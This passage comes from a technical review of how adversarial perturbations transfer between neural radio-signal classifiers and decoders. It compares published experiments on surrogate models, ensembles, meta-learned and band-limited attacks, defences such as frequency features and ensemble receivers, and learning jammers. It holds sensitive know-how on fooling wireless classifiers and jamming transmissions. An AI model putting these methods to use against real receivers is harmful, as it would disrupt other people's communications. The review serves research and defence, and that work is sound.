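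VT-CNN2 showed the same pattern. At an SNR of 16 dB and a PSR of about -15.7 dB, white-box DeepFool cut its accuracy to 17.3%. At nearly the same power, accuracy was 43.7% when the perturbations came from a surrogate that differed only in its seed. With a surrogate of another type, accuracy was 63.2%.

This is likely because DeepFool, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, stops close to the surrogate's boundary and leaves no margin for a target whose boundary differs. FGSM uses its full perturbation budget even when a smaller perturbation would fool the surrogate, and the excess makes up for part of the difference between the two boundaries.

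The Carlini-Wagner attack also transferred poorly in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, by Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021). They computed perturbations on VT-CNN2 and applied them to an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs the receiver averages. All the networks in the ensemble shared one architecture and one form of input. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack at its lowest confidence setting, accuracy was 16.5% for VT-CNN2 and 75.3% for the ensemble. Under BIM, which uses a fixed perturbation budget, accuracy at a PNR of 8 dB was 22.2% for VT-CNN2 and 25.9% for the ensemble. Because BIM transferred almost completely, the ensemble's resistance to the Carlini-Wagner attack is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker willing to use more power.

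### Other pairs of architectures

Sahay and colleagues are more optimistic than Zhang and colleagues about how well a receiver resists attack when the attacker doesn't know its architecture. They tested four networks: fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, and convolutional-recurrent (two convolutional layers followed by an LSTM layer). The networks had to distinguish only CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 and QPSK, at an SNR of 18 dB. BIM perturbations computed on any of the other three networks caused almost no errors in the convolutional-recurrent one at PNRs up to about 1 dB. Perturbations computed on the convolutional-recurrent network had little effect on the recurrent one at nearly all the powers tested.

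Sahay and colleagues found that, in every case, the network receiving a transferred perturbation was more accurate than the network on which the attacker computed it. Some pairs of networks blocked the attack almost completely, but others only weakened it, so the conclusion that attacks on these architectures are "not directly transferable" overstates the results.

Much of the apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues comes from differences in perturbation power. At an SNR of 18 dB, a PNR of 1 dB is a PSR of -17 dB, about 5 dB below the level at which the wrong type of surrogate halved the protocol classifier's accuracy. Four modulations that a network can separate with about 99% accuracy at high SNR are also farther apart than the full set of 11. The architecture may matter as well, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

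Names such as "convolutional" and "recurrent" only roughly indicate how similar two networks are. The attacker can't compute the cosine, which requires the target's gradient, but the receiver's owner can. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose that owners compare networks by centred kernel alignment. This method feeds the same inputs to two networks, checks whether both represent the same inputs as similar, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The owner would then attack the target with perturbations made on at least one similar and one dissimilar surrogate. For convolutional image networks, Cox and Bunzel suggest treating a score above about 0.55 as similar and below about 0.35 as dissimilar. They report no experiments, and the thresholds may not suit radio networks.

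Transformers, a newer type of network, cut the window into short patches and use learned weights to combine information from all of them. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer from one transformer to another on 1,000 windows from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. The target had about 231,000 parameters, and the two surrogates had 103,000 and 802,000. Both surrogates used different patch sizes and layer widths from the target.

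At a PNR of -10 dB (here a PSR of -20 dB), PGD perturbations from either surrogate left the target with an error rate of about 36%, even though one surrogate was eight times the size of the other. White-box PGD at the same power produced an error rate of about 63%, judging by the differences in accuracy that Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues report.

The 36% includes windows that the transformer would have misclassified anyway. Its error rate was already about 21% with perturbations from the smaller surrogate at a PNR of -20 dB, where the perturbation has only a hundredth of the noise power. Raising the PNR to -10 dB added about 16 percentage points, which is a real effect for such a weak signal but much smaller than the full 36%.

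Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues also trained the target to resist perturbations by making its internal weighting of patches resemble that of a larger, already hardened transformer. At a PNR of -10 dB, the hardened target kept 80% accuracy against PGD perturbations crafted on the smaller surrogate and about 63% against white-box PGD. Testing it only with transferred perturbations would therefore overestimate its robustness.

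These results concern transformers trained for the task on one dataset. Classifiers built on a published pretrained radio model could be more vulnerable, because an attacker could start from the same weights.

### I/Q samples and frequency features

A receiver need not feed I/Q samples to its classifier. It can first apply the discrete Fourier transform, which expresses a window of $\ell$ complex samples $x[k]$ as the strengths and phases of $\ell$ frequencies:

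$$X[p] = \sum_{k=0}^{\ell-1} x[k] \, e^{-j 2\pi pk/\ell}, \qquad p = 0, \dots, \ell-1.$$

The Fourier transform loses no information and preserves the ratio of perturbation power to signal power, so a perturbation added to the time samples is just as strong, relative to the signal, when it reaches a classifier that takes frequencies as input. Using frequencies can protect the receiver only if the network learns different decision boundaries from them. This is plausible for a convolutional network, because its short filters would combine neighbouring frequencies instead of neighbouring samples.

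Sahay, Brinton and Love (2020), in *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries*, first tested whether perturbations carry over from an I/Q classifier to a frequency classifier. The attacker had full knowledge of the I/Q classifier but none of the frequency classifier. On clean signals, the two convolutional networks had accuracies of 98.9% and 99.2%. At the highest power tested, FGSM reduced the I/Q network's accuracy to 23.6% and the frequency network's to 76.8%. With BIM, the figures were 20.6% and 73.5%. Averaged over all FGSM powers, the frequency version was more accurate than the I/Q version by 38 percentage points for the convolutional network, 21 for the recurrent, 13 for the convolutional-recurrent and 11 for the fully connected one.

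In 2021, Sahay and colleagues also tested transfer from frequency networks to I/Q networks and added a second dataset. On the four modulations of the earlier test, an FGSM perturbation computed on the convolutional I/Q network at a PNR of 5 dB left that network with 39.1% accuracy and its frequency counterpart with 89.5%. In the other direction, a perturbation computed on the convolutional-recurrent frequency network left that network with 31.0% accuracy and its I/Q counterpart with 94.3%, within about five points of the I/Q network's accuracy on clean signals.

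The second dataset, RadioML2018.01a, provided windows of on-off keying, 8ASK, BPSK and FM, again at an SNR of 18 dB. In the table, the number before the arrow is the accuracy of the network on which the attacker computed the perturbation, and the number after it is the accuracy of the same type of network with the other kind of input. Clean accuracy was between 98% and 100% throughout.

| Perturbation computed on | Type of network | PNR 0 dB | PNR 5 dB | PNR 10 dB |
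|---|---|---|---|---|
| I/Q network (FGSM) | fully connected | 88% → 92% | 66% → 81% | 52% → 71% |
| I/Q network (FGSM) | convolutional | 95% → 96% | 86% → 92% | 44% → 87% |
| I/Q network (FGSM) | recurrent | 69% → 96% | 64% → 90% | 54% → 86% |
| I/Q network (FGSM) | convolutional-recurrent | 59% → 73% | 37% → 53% | 26% → 40% |
| Frequency network (BIM) | fully connected | 70% → 95% | 53% → 80% | 43% → 64% |
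| Frequency network (BIM) | convolutional | 62% → 78% | 60% → 64% | 62% → 74% |
| Frequency network (BIM) | recurrent | 73% → 81% | 71% → 78% | 68% → 75% |
| Frequency network (BIM) | convolutional-recurrent | 88% → 98% | 58% → 91% | 15% → 63% |

Transfer almost vanished for the recurrent network under FGSM. At a PNR of -10 dB, the perturbation cut the I/Q version's accuracy to 69.4%, while the frequency version stayed at 98.9%, practically its clean accuracy. Transfer was much stronger for other networks. BIM perturbations computed on the convolutional frequency network harmed its I/Q counterpart nearly as much as the network itself at 5 dB, and the convolutional-recurrent frequency network lost most of its accuracy to perturbations from the I/Q side at 10 dB. Switching a receiver to frequency features could therefore protect it a lot or very little, depending on the network.

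The table does not show whether transfer is easier in one direction than the other, because each direction was tested with a different attack. It also omits the most useful comparison, between a transferred perturbation and a white-box perturbation of the same kind on the same target. A frequency network might resist transferred FGSM only because its gradients are small and it resists every attack. This seems unlikely for the convolutional network. At a PNR of 0 dB, its frequency version had 96% accuracy under FGSM perturbations transferred from the I/Q version but only 62% under white-box BIM. BIM is usually the stronger method, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the gradients of the two versions point in different directions.

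Sahay and colleagues don't compare these results with the effect of noise of equal power. At a PNR of 10 dB, such noise would lower the SNR from 18 to about 7.6 dB, where they say modulation classifiers still work well. So when a frequency network's accuracy falls to 40%, the cause is probably the shape of the perturbation and not just its power.

The protection may come partly from training the networks separately, not only from the Fourier transform. A fully connected first layer can compute any weighted sum of its inputs, including the Fourier transform, so the I/Q and frequency versions of a fully connected network can represent exactly the same classifiers. As one would expect from this, the fully connected network showed the smallest average difference in the 2020 paper. On RadioML2018.01a, however, BIM perturbations from the frequency version left the I/Q version 20 to 26 points more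 accurate, so the two versions can evidently still learn different boundaries.

Sahay and colleagues used these findings to build a defence that averages the outputs of convolutional and convolutional-recurrent networks, some fed I/Q samples and others fed frequency-domain data. It kept 90.5% accuracy against BIM perturbations computed on VT-CNN2 at a PNR of 8 dB. They also trained the networks on noisy copies of the signals, so averaging does not account for all of the improvement. All the perturbations arrived with perfect timing and without passing through a channel, which favours the attacker.

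### Classifiers that are not neural networks

Some receivers use older classification methods, so an attacker with only a neural surrogate would want to know whether its perturbations also work on them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama and colleagues tested this with a neural network that had four fully connected hidden layers, trained on the eight digital modulations of RML2016.10a. They computed Carlini-Wagner perturbations with full knowledge of this network, then gave the perturbed signals to conventional classifiers, including a nearest-neighbour rule, a support vector machine, naive Bayes, linear discriminant analysis, a decision tree, a random forest and two boosting methods. They report that accuracy dropped for all the conventional classifiers, which they call "equally vulnerable".

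The experiment by Usama and colleagues doesn't establish that different kinds of classifier are equally vulnerable. They plot accuracy against SNR before and after the attack, but don't report the perturbation power or compare the attack with noise. The linear argument doesn't apply to a decision tree, which compares single inputs with fixed thresholds. Its output is constant almost everywhere, so it has no useful gradient, and a small perturbation matters only if it pushes an input across a threshold. Equal vulnerability would be especially surprising for a Carlini-Wagner perturbation, which Sahay and colleagues found to transfer badly even to other neural networks.

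One possible explanation is that the perturbations were not small. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and uses more power where the network is more confident, which is usually at high SNR. Consistent with this, Usama and colleagues found a clear drop as the SNR rose. Without the perturbation power or a noise control, though, we can't distinguish a transferred perturbation from ordinary interference.

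The conventional classifiers in this experiment received the same 256 raw numbers as the neural network, whereas older modulation recognisers usually work from hand-designed statistics. A perturbation that exploits the details of individual samples might largely average out in such statistics, or it might shift them, and this experiment can't show which.

### Is a chosen wrong label harder to transfer?

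All of these radio experiments count any wrong label as a success. A targeted attacker needs one particular label, which should be harder to obtain from an unknown target. Write $z_k$ for the score the target gives to class $k$. If the true class is $y$, a non-targeted attack needs

$$z_k > z_y \quad \text{for at least one } k \neq y,$$

while a targeted attack with the desired class $t$ needs

$$z_t > z_k \quad \text{for every } k \neq t.$$

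When the gradients of the surrogate and the target classifier differ, part of the perturbation's power goes into directions the attacker did not intend, which can raise the score of a third class. If the target classifier then picks that class, a non-targeted attack succeeds by luck but a targeted attack fails. With 11 modulations, any of the ten wrong labels is acceptable to a non-targeted attacker, compared with only one for a targeted attacker.

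Experiments on images support this. *S$^4$ST* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the surrogate's confidence. During an ordinary targeted attack, the surrogate soon becomes almost certain of the desired label, its gradient shrinks towards zero, and further steps fit the perturbation more closely to that one network. The surrogate's internal features then quickly stop matching those of the unknown models.

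Radio researchers have mostly relied on the finding from image classification that targeted perturbations rarely keep their intended label when they transfer. Sahay and colleagues cite earlier work on this as their reason for testing only non-targeted attacks. Bair and colleagues studied the limits of targeted attacks on modulation classifiers in 2019, but Usama and colleagues describe that study's setting as white-box, so it concerns a problem other than transfer.

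The errors that Sahay and colleagues recorded in 2020 provide some indirect evidence from radio. Their perturbations were non-targeted, yet they pushed most signals on the convolutional I/Q network into a single class, PAM4. The frequency network classified most CPFSK and GFSK signals correctly under the same perturbations, and the main remaining confusion was between PAM4 and QPSK. An attacker who had seen only the I/Q surrogate might have wrongly concluded that it could make almost any signal pass for PAM4.

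## Can an attacker make perturbations that carry over more reliably?

A perturbation can overfit the surrogate used to compute it, with much of its power going into exploiting features that the target does not share. Exploiting these features raises the surrogate's loss just as exploiting shared ones does, so the attacker can't detect the overfitting from the attack's success on the surrogate, and further optimisation may make it worse.

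Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmarked attacks on image classifiers in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They computed perturbations on ResNet-50, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, and applied them to 12 other classifiers, five of which had defences. One-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images, and a ten-step version fooled it on 99.6%. But the one-step attack transferred better, with an average error rate of 28.7% on the 12 other classifiers, compared with 21.7% for the ten-step version.

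### Momentum

The simplest remedy is the momentum method (MIM) that Lin and colleagues tried on radio signals. At each step the attacker adds the new gradient to a running total $m_t$ and moves according to the total:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back into the permitted range. Gradient components that keep their sign from step to step accumulate, while those that change sign cancel out. The method relies on other networks sharing the steady components.

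In the image benchmark, momentum raised the average error rate on the 12 other classifiers from 21.7% to 33.1%. Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that momentum helps, since MIM did about as well as FGSM against their unknown target while the other iterative methods did worse.

Both comparisons limit the largest change to any single number but not the total power, which probably favors momentum. With ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, the change to a number reaches the limit $\varepsilon$ only if every step has the same sign. If two of the ten steps go the other way, the change ends at $0.6\,\varepsilon$, which has 4.4 dB less power. Momentum makes such reversals rarer, so its perturbations may simply be stronger. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models*, found a similar difference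 in power on radio signals. FGSM pushed every sample to the limit, while PGD left many samples below it. For a photograph, the limit stands for visibility and the extra power doesn't matter, but in a radio attack the transmitter has to supply it.

### Several surrogates at once

An attacker can also compute one perturbation on an ensemble of surrogates. There are three common ways to fuse their outputs: averaging the predicted probabilities, the raw scores or the losses. With $K$ surrogates and weights $w_k$ that add up to one, the last option gives the objective

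$$\max_r \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, L(\theta_k, x + r, y).$$

Its gradient is the weighted average of the surrogates' gradients, so the earlier argument about angles extends to ensembles. Suppose that all gradients have equal length, that each surrogate's gradient has cosine $\rho$ with the target's, and that any two surrogates' gradients have cosine $\sigma$ with each other. The cosine between their plain average and the target's gradient is then

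$$\cos\varphi_K = \rho\, \sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\sigma}}.$$

If $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.25, using four surrogates raises the cosine from 0.25 to 0.38, which reduces the perturbation power the attacker needs by 3.6 dB. No number of surrogates can reduce it by more than 6 dB. If the surrogates resemble one another much more than they resemble the target, with $\sigma$ at 0.8, the reduction is at most 1 dB. Variety among the surrogates therefore matters more than their number, and an attacker who trains all of them on the same few recordings may gain little.

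The image benchmark included an attack that used momentum, an ensemble of four convolutional surrogates, and the same pixel limit as before. The table gives error rates on four transformers, which the attacker had not used, and on two defended classifiers.

| Attack | Surrogates | Four transformers (average) | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 1 | 16.0% | 40.0% | 15.8% |
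| FGSM, ten steps | 1 | 12.3% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 1 | 22.8% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 1 | 46.7% | 41.9% | 22.9% |
| Momentum, plain ensemble | 4 | 54.4% | 43.4% | 20.6% |
| OPS | 1 | 94.8% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

The ensemble more than doubled the error rate that momentum alone achieved on the transformers, but it needed four times as many gradient computations. Variance tuning came close to the ensemble's error rate with a single surrogate. It corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby inputs, so the attacker can get some of the benefit of averaging without training more networks. OPS goes further and computes gradients under many random changes to both the input and the surrogate.

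More elaborate ensembles did not reliably improve on plain averaging. Wang and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that methods which adjust the surrogates' weights or gradients outperform it. Averaged over all 13 classifiers, including the four surrogates, plain averaging had a success rate of 66.8%, while the four methods they cite scored 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. A method that samples many variants of the surrogates did better, at 74.1%.

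Plain fusion also failed when the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, succeeding on at most 0.9% of images for each of the four transformers. But an attack that learns how best to transform the input image succeeded on between 42% and 94% of images against the same networks, using one surrogate.

### Keeping the perturbation inside the signal's band

Zhang, Fu and colleagues restrict the perturbation to the frequencies that the signal itself occupies. Their main aim is concealment, because gradient attacks put energy at frequencies where the signal has little, and this shows up in a spectrum plot. Their spectrum-focused attack optimises the perturbation's frequency coefficients $s[k]$ directly. For RML2016.10a, which has eight samples per symbol, they allow 31 of the 128 frequencies and keep the rest at zero. An inverse Fourier transform turns the coefficients into time samples,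 which the attacker clips to the permitted range and adds to the window. The coefficients then change by

$$s_{m+1} = s_m - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{s_m} \ell), \qquad \ell = -\log_{10}(1 - q_y + 10^{-6}),$$

where $q_y$ is the surrogate's confidence in the correct class. The published rule has a plus sign, which would make the surrogate more confident in the correct answer and is presumably a misprint.

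Restricting the perturbation to the band could in principle help transfer. If the surrogate's and the target's gradients agree only inside the band, any perturbation energy outside it is wasted. The gain would be modest, however. In the older attacks that Zhang, Fu and colleagues measured, at least 22% of the perturbation's energy lay outside the band. For a perturbation with 22% outside, moving that energy inside would add about 1 dB of useful power.

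They tested the attack on all of RML2016.10a, transferring perturbations between five networks: VGG-11, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and their own DeepModNet. With full knowledge of the target, the attack reduced accuracy to between 5% and 14%. When the perturbation came from one of the other four networks, accuracy stayed between 26% and 41%, averaging 35.7% over the 20 pairs. Random guessing would score 9%. Without an attack, the networks that Jafarigol and colleagues retrained averaged 47% to 60%, so a transferred perturbation probably turns between a quarter and two fifths of the correct answers into errors. ResNet-50 was the best surrogate on average, and using it against the closely related ResNet-18 gave the lowest transferred accuracy, 26.2%.

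Restricting the perturbations to a frequency band did not by itself make them carry over better. The spectrum-focused attack lost more of its effect against an unknown target than FGSM, PGD or a universal perturbation, which Zhang, Fu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They ran it for 100 steps and PGD for 10, so the extra steps may be responsible rather than the band restriction. The evidence that the restriction helps conceal the perturbation is clearer, because only 1.7% of the perturbation's energy fell outside the band. Keeping the energy inside the band also matters when the receiver filters its input.

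### Rehearsing the transfer with meta-learning

To counter the overfitting, Zhang, Fu and colleagues added meta-learning, a family of methods that train on many small tasks in order to do well on a new one. Each task here imitates a transfer attack:

1. Train a pool of surrogates. Theirs combined four architectures with three training algorithms, which makes 12 networks if they trained every combination once.
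2. Pick four networks at random and set one of them aside.
3. Average the scores of the other three and take 50 steps of the spectrum-focused attack against the average. This is the "meta-train" phase, which plays the part of a white-box attack.
4. Take one step against the network set aside. This "meta-test" phase plays the part of the unknown target.
5. Pass the perturbation on to the next task and repeat, for 15 tasks in all.

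Zhang, Fu and colleagues say that the alternation reduces the difference between the gradients of known and unknown models. However, the update rule has no term that measures this difference, and only one step in 51 uses the network set aside. The other steps use changing groups of three networks, so the method is mostly an ensemble attack with rotating members. They don't compare it with a plain ensemble of the whole pool, which would show whether the alternation adds anything.

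The paper reports that the meta-learned attack outperformed PGD against an unknown target, but it shows the gain only as curves over SNR. The text names GoogLeNet as the target, while the plot's caption names DeepModNet. If the caption is right, the result is not a fair test of transfer, because DeepModNet was in the surrogate pool.

### Mixing in a second signal

*Adversarial Sample Generation Method for Modulated Signals Based on Edge-Linear Combination* (2025) uses no gradient at all. Its attacker wants to hide a transmission's modulation from a jammer, and does so by adding a faint copy of some other signal:

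$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\, x_j, \qquad 0.05 \le \alpha \le 0.07.$$

Here $x_i$ is the signal to disguise and $x_j$ is the one mixed in. The method assumes that a network's decision boundaries can lie very close to its training examples, so that a small shift towards the right $x_j$ crosses one. To find that $x_j$, the attacker draws a random sample of signals, mixes each with every other, submits the mixtures to a classifier and counts the wrong labels. For each modulation and noise level, the attacker keeps the $x_j$ that caused the most errors and reuses it in later attacks.

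The added signal is weak, at 22.5 to 25.6 dB below the original if both signals have equal energy and the same scaling. Finding it can take many queries, since testing every ordered pair among 100 signals takes 9,900. An attacker who submits the mixtures to a surrogate still needs the selected signal to transfer to the target. Submitting them to the target instead makes the method a query attack, which requires a receiver that reveals its labels.

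*Adversarial Sample Generation Method for Modulated Signals Based on Edge-Linear Combination* reports an average accuracy reduction of 30% compared with gradient attacks in what it calls the white-box setting. This is surprising because, to first order, a perturbation along the gradient raises the loss at least as much as any other perturbation of the same energy. Unequal power or poorly tuned gradient attacks could explain the result. In the black-box setting, the paper claims a higher success rate than random noise with the same mixing coefficient. Any useful shaped perturbation should beat noise, so this comparison can't show whether the method transfers better than FGSM perturbations computed on an ordinary surrogate.

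### A genetic algorithm over several decoders

*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* combines surrogates in a different way, but its targets are learned communication decoders rather than signal classifiers. Both choose one answer from a fixed list, but a decoder network identifies the message a cooperating transmitter sent instead of the modulation, and its designers train it together with the transmitter.

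The attacker knows how many bits each message carries, how many complex samples represent it, and the type of channel. It trains $T$ surrogate systems to do the same job and then searches for one perturbation to add to every message:

1. Create 100 candidate perturbations, some random and some based on gradients, scale them to the power budget, and assign each to one surrogate.
2. Score each candidate by the share of messages that its surrogate decodes wrongly.
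3. Combine pairs of candidates and change some of the results at random. Candidates assigned to different surrogates combine with a certain probability, which rises when their offspring score better than the parents and falls when they don't.
4. Keep the best candidates and repeat for 250 generations.
5. Take the best perturbation for each surrogate and find the direction that these have most in common. The calculation is the one Sadeghi and Larsson applied to gradients.

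The surrogates were fully connected and the unseen target was convolutional. The next table gives the share of messages the target decoded wrongly when the ratio of bit energy to noise density was 14 dB, a level at which a decoder would make few errors without an attack. The older attack also uses surrogates and shifts its perturbation randomly in time. "Separate searches" means running a genetic algorithm on each surrogate alone and combining the results as in step 5.

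| Surrogates | Joint genetic search | Separate searches | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 1.40% | 0.86% | 0.77% |
| 14 | 1.40% | 0.87% | 0.77% |

Increasing the number of surrogates from four to ten raised the error rate far more than changing the search method did. The error rate rose 28-fold with the joint search and 19-fold with the older attack, while the joint search never did more than twice as much damage as the older attack. Adding four more surrogates did not raise the error rate further. The joint search's advantage also depends on the noise. At 4 dB with ten surrogates, the two attacks had nearly equal error rates of 12.43% and 12.42%.

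Transfer may be easier between decoders than between signal classifiers. One of the systems uses seven complex samples per message, so a perturbation has only 14 numbers. By the earlier reasoning about random directions, even random noise would be only about 11.5 dB less efficient than an ideal perturbation, compared with 24 dB for a window of 256 numbers. The type of network also mattered little. A perturbation with a quarter of the signal's power, computed on one fully connected decoder, raised the error rate of three fully connected variants from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.0%, and that of a convolutional decoder from 2.4% to 8.7%. By contrast, in Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler's protocol tests, using the wrong type of network weakened the attack by about 7 dB.

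### Do the gains survive a fair comparison?

Wang and colleagues tested published attacks under common settings because they suspected that many papers had chosen weak baselines. Several gradient methods did worse than variance tuning, an earlier method. Variance tuning had an average success rate of 52.7% over the 13 classifiers, compared with 36.3% and 39.9% for two of its successors. The tests confirmed other gains, with the best gradient method averaging 77.5%, about twice the 38.3% for momentum alone.

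The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses the same limit on pixel changes for every method, and usually the same number of steps, but it doesn't fix the amount of computation. Many of the strongest methods compute gradients at several points in every step, so Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report how much computation their methods use. How much this matters to a radio attacker depends on the attack. A universal perturbation can take hours to compute because it is prepared in advance. An attack tailored to a received window has to finish almost immediately, since a 128-sample window may last only 128 microseconds.

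By this standard, the evidence for the meta-learned spectrum attack is weak. It takes 765 steps, most of them through three networks, whereas PGD takes 10. It also uses a pool of surrogates, and Zhang, Fu and colleagues don't say whether PGD had the same pool. They didn't compare it with momentum or a plain ensemble, the two remedies that need the least computation. The power comparison is less of a concern for the basic spectrum-focused attack, whose perturbations had only about half the energy of FGSM's at the same peak limit. The researchers don't report the energy of the meta-learned version's perturbations, so its gain at equal power is unknown.

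The genetic algorithm's result is the better supported of the two because its comparisons are fairer. All the attacks on decoders have the same power budget, and the surrogate-based attacks being compared use the same method to combine the surrogates' perturbations. With ten surrogates, the joint search also took less time than ten separate searches (10.3 minutes against 13.8). However, decoding is further from signal classification than the task in the other result.

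### Training the receiver against many surrogates

A receiver's owner can train surrogates too. Owfi and colleagues combine 11 network architectures with five attacks (FGSM, PGD, MIM, Carlini-Wagner and Sadeghi and Larsson's principal-direction method), which gives 55 different sources of perturbed signals. Their classifier trains on 50 of them using meta-learning, this time on the side of the defence. In each round, they generate perturbed signals from one source and divide them into two sets. The first set updates a temporary copy of the classifier's weights $\theta$:

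$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{support}}(\theta).$$

The second set tests the copy, and its loss determines the permanent change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{query}}(\theta').$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. This procedure favours weights that resist an attack after a few corrections, rather than weights that already resist the known attacks, as ordinary training would. After deployment, the classifier can adapt using a few labelled pilot signals, which the transmitter sends for calibration.

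Owfi and colleagues test on the remaining five sources, using a second dataset, RadioML2018.01a, and only the seven modulations that both datasets share. Only the data and the combinations of attack method and architecture are certain to be new, although they describe the attacks as completely unseen. Each attack method accounts for 11 of the 55 sources, so every method still appears in training. Each architecture accounts for exactly five sources, so one could be new if the test set contains all five of its sources. Each of the 55 sources uses a single surrogate, which leaves ensembles, meta-learned perturbations and band-limited perturbations untested.

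The image benchmark suggests why this omission matters. Switching from one surrogate to an ensemble of four raised the error rate of its adversarially trained network, which had learned from perturbed images, only from 40.6% to 43.4%. The network would probably have made some of those errors without any attack. DiffPure, another defence, adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. Its error rate against the same ensemble was 20.6%. Under OPS, with one surrogate and the same pixel limit, the error rates rose to 60.9% for the adversarially trained network and 88.9% for DiffPure.

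## Can a surrogate be trained from intercepted signals alone?

Momentum, ensembles and meta-learning all start from a set of labelled signals. In most experiments so far, the attacker took this set from the target's own benchmark, but an attacker facing a real receiver has to collect one. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* describes surrogate attacks as using "only adversary-accessible data", which for a radio attacker means the signals that reach its own antenna.

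A surrogate learns from pairs of signals and labels, but interception provides only the signals. The intercepted signals also differ from those the target receives, because they reach the attacker through a different channel and with different noise. A surrogate trained on them therefore learns decision boundaries fitted to signals as received at the attacker's location.

### Where the labels come from

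The attacker can label the intercepted signals itself. The target's classifier must identify the modulation from a short window, but the attacker can record a transmission for a full second, identify the modulation with slow, careful methods, and give the same label to every window cut from the recording. At a million samples per second, one correct identification labels about 7,800 windows of 128 samples. However, these windows all share one transmitter and one channel, so the attacker needs many such recordings.

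These labels are the true classes, not the target's outputs, so a surrogate trained on them learns the same task as the target but nothing about its particular errors. Using another neural network to assign the labels gains little, because the surrogate would learn to imitate that network, which the attacker could have used as the surrogate instead.

The target's visible behaviour can also supply labels. A radio that looks for a free channel transmits when its classifier decides "noise" and stays silent when it decides "signal", so anyone nearby can infer the decision. But the radio may also stay silent because it has nothing to send. If it has data for only half of the windows it classifies as noise, the attacker will mislabel the other half. A receiver that only listens, as in electronic support, may not react visibly, so the attacker would have to label the signals from its own analysis.

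### Jammers that learn from acknowledgements

In *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks*, Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi (2018) simulated a jammer that learns by observation. A transmitter shares a channel with a background source. At the start of each time slot, the transmitter measures the received power, and a small neural network classifies the channel as idle or busy from the last ten measurements. If the result is idle, the transmitter sends a packet, and the receiver returns a short acknowledgement (ACK) if the transmission succeeds.

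The jammer measures power at its own location and notes whether an ACK follows. It only has to detect the ACK, not decode it. Erpek and colleagues assume it always can, because radios usually code ACKs to get through at a lower SNR than data.

The jammer collected 1,000 labelled samples and trained on half of them. Over 500 new slots, it missed 16 of the 383 packets that would have got through and raised 17 false alarms in the other 117 slots. Throughput fell from 0.766 to 0.050 packets per slot. Throughput was 0.140 with a jammer that reacted only to the current power measurement, and 0.383 with one that jammed a random half of the slots.

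The trained and random jammers did not use equal power, since the error counts imply that the trained jammer transmitted in 384 of the 500 slots. But when Erpek and colleagues limited the trained jammer's average power to 40% of its maximum, it still cut throughput to 0.170, less than half the throughput under random jamming, which used more power.

The jammer's network decides only when to transmit. The jammer sends ordinary interference, which on average reaches the receiver as strong as the packet. The experiment is good evidence that a radio can learn to predict another radio's successful transmissions by listening, but it didn't test whether perturbations computed on such a network would fool the transmitter's classifier.

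The labels are also slightly wrong for that purpose. In the run without jamming, 17 of 400 packets failed because of random channel conditions, so an attacker who treated a missing ACK as "busy" would mislabel about 4% of the transmitter's "idle" decisions. These errors don't matter for a jammer that targets only packets that would otherwise succeed.

Collecting 500 training samples at one measurement per second takes 500 seconds. Erpek and colleagues shortened the collection time with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one generates synthetic samples and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The next table shows the jammer's error rates with and without the synthetic samples.

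| Real samples | Invented samples | Missed packets | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 500 | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 0 | 10.9% | 4.5% |

With the GAN, the jammer had its training set after 33 seconds. The GAN's synthetic samples contain no new measurements, so they can help only by filling in between the ten real samples. That may be enough when the input is ten power readings and the label depends mostly on whether they are high or low. Windows of 256 I/Q numbers from 11 modulations have far more structure, and ten examples would not cover all 11 classes.

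A transmitter can spoil a jammer's training labels when those labels come from the transmitter's own behaviour. Erpek and colleagues had the transmitter deliberately act against its classifier in the slots where the classifier was most confident. When it did this in 20% of the slots, the retrained jammer missed 33% of the packets and throughput recovered to 0.216. More frequent wrong actions did more harm than good. The defence reduced throughput further against the two simpler jammers, which do not learn from the ACKs.

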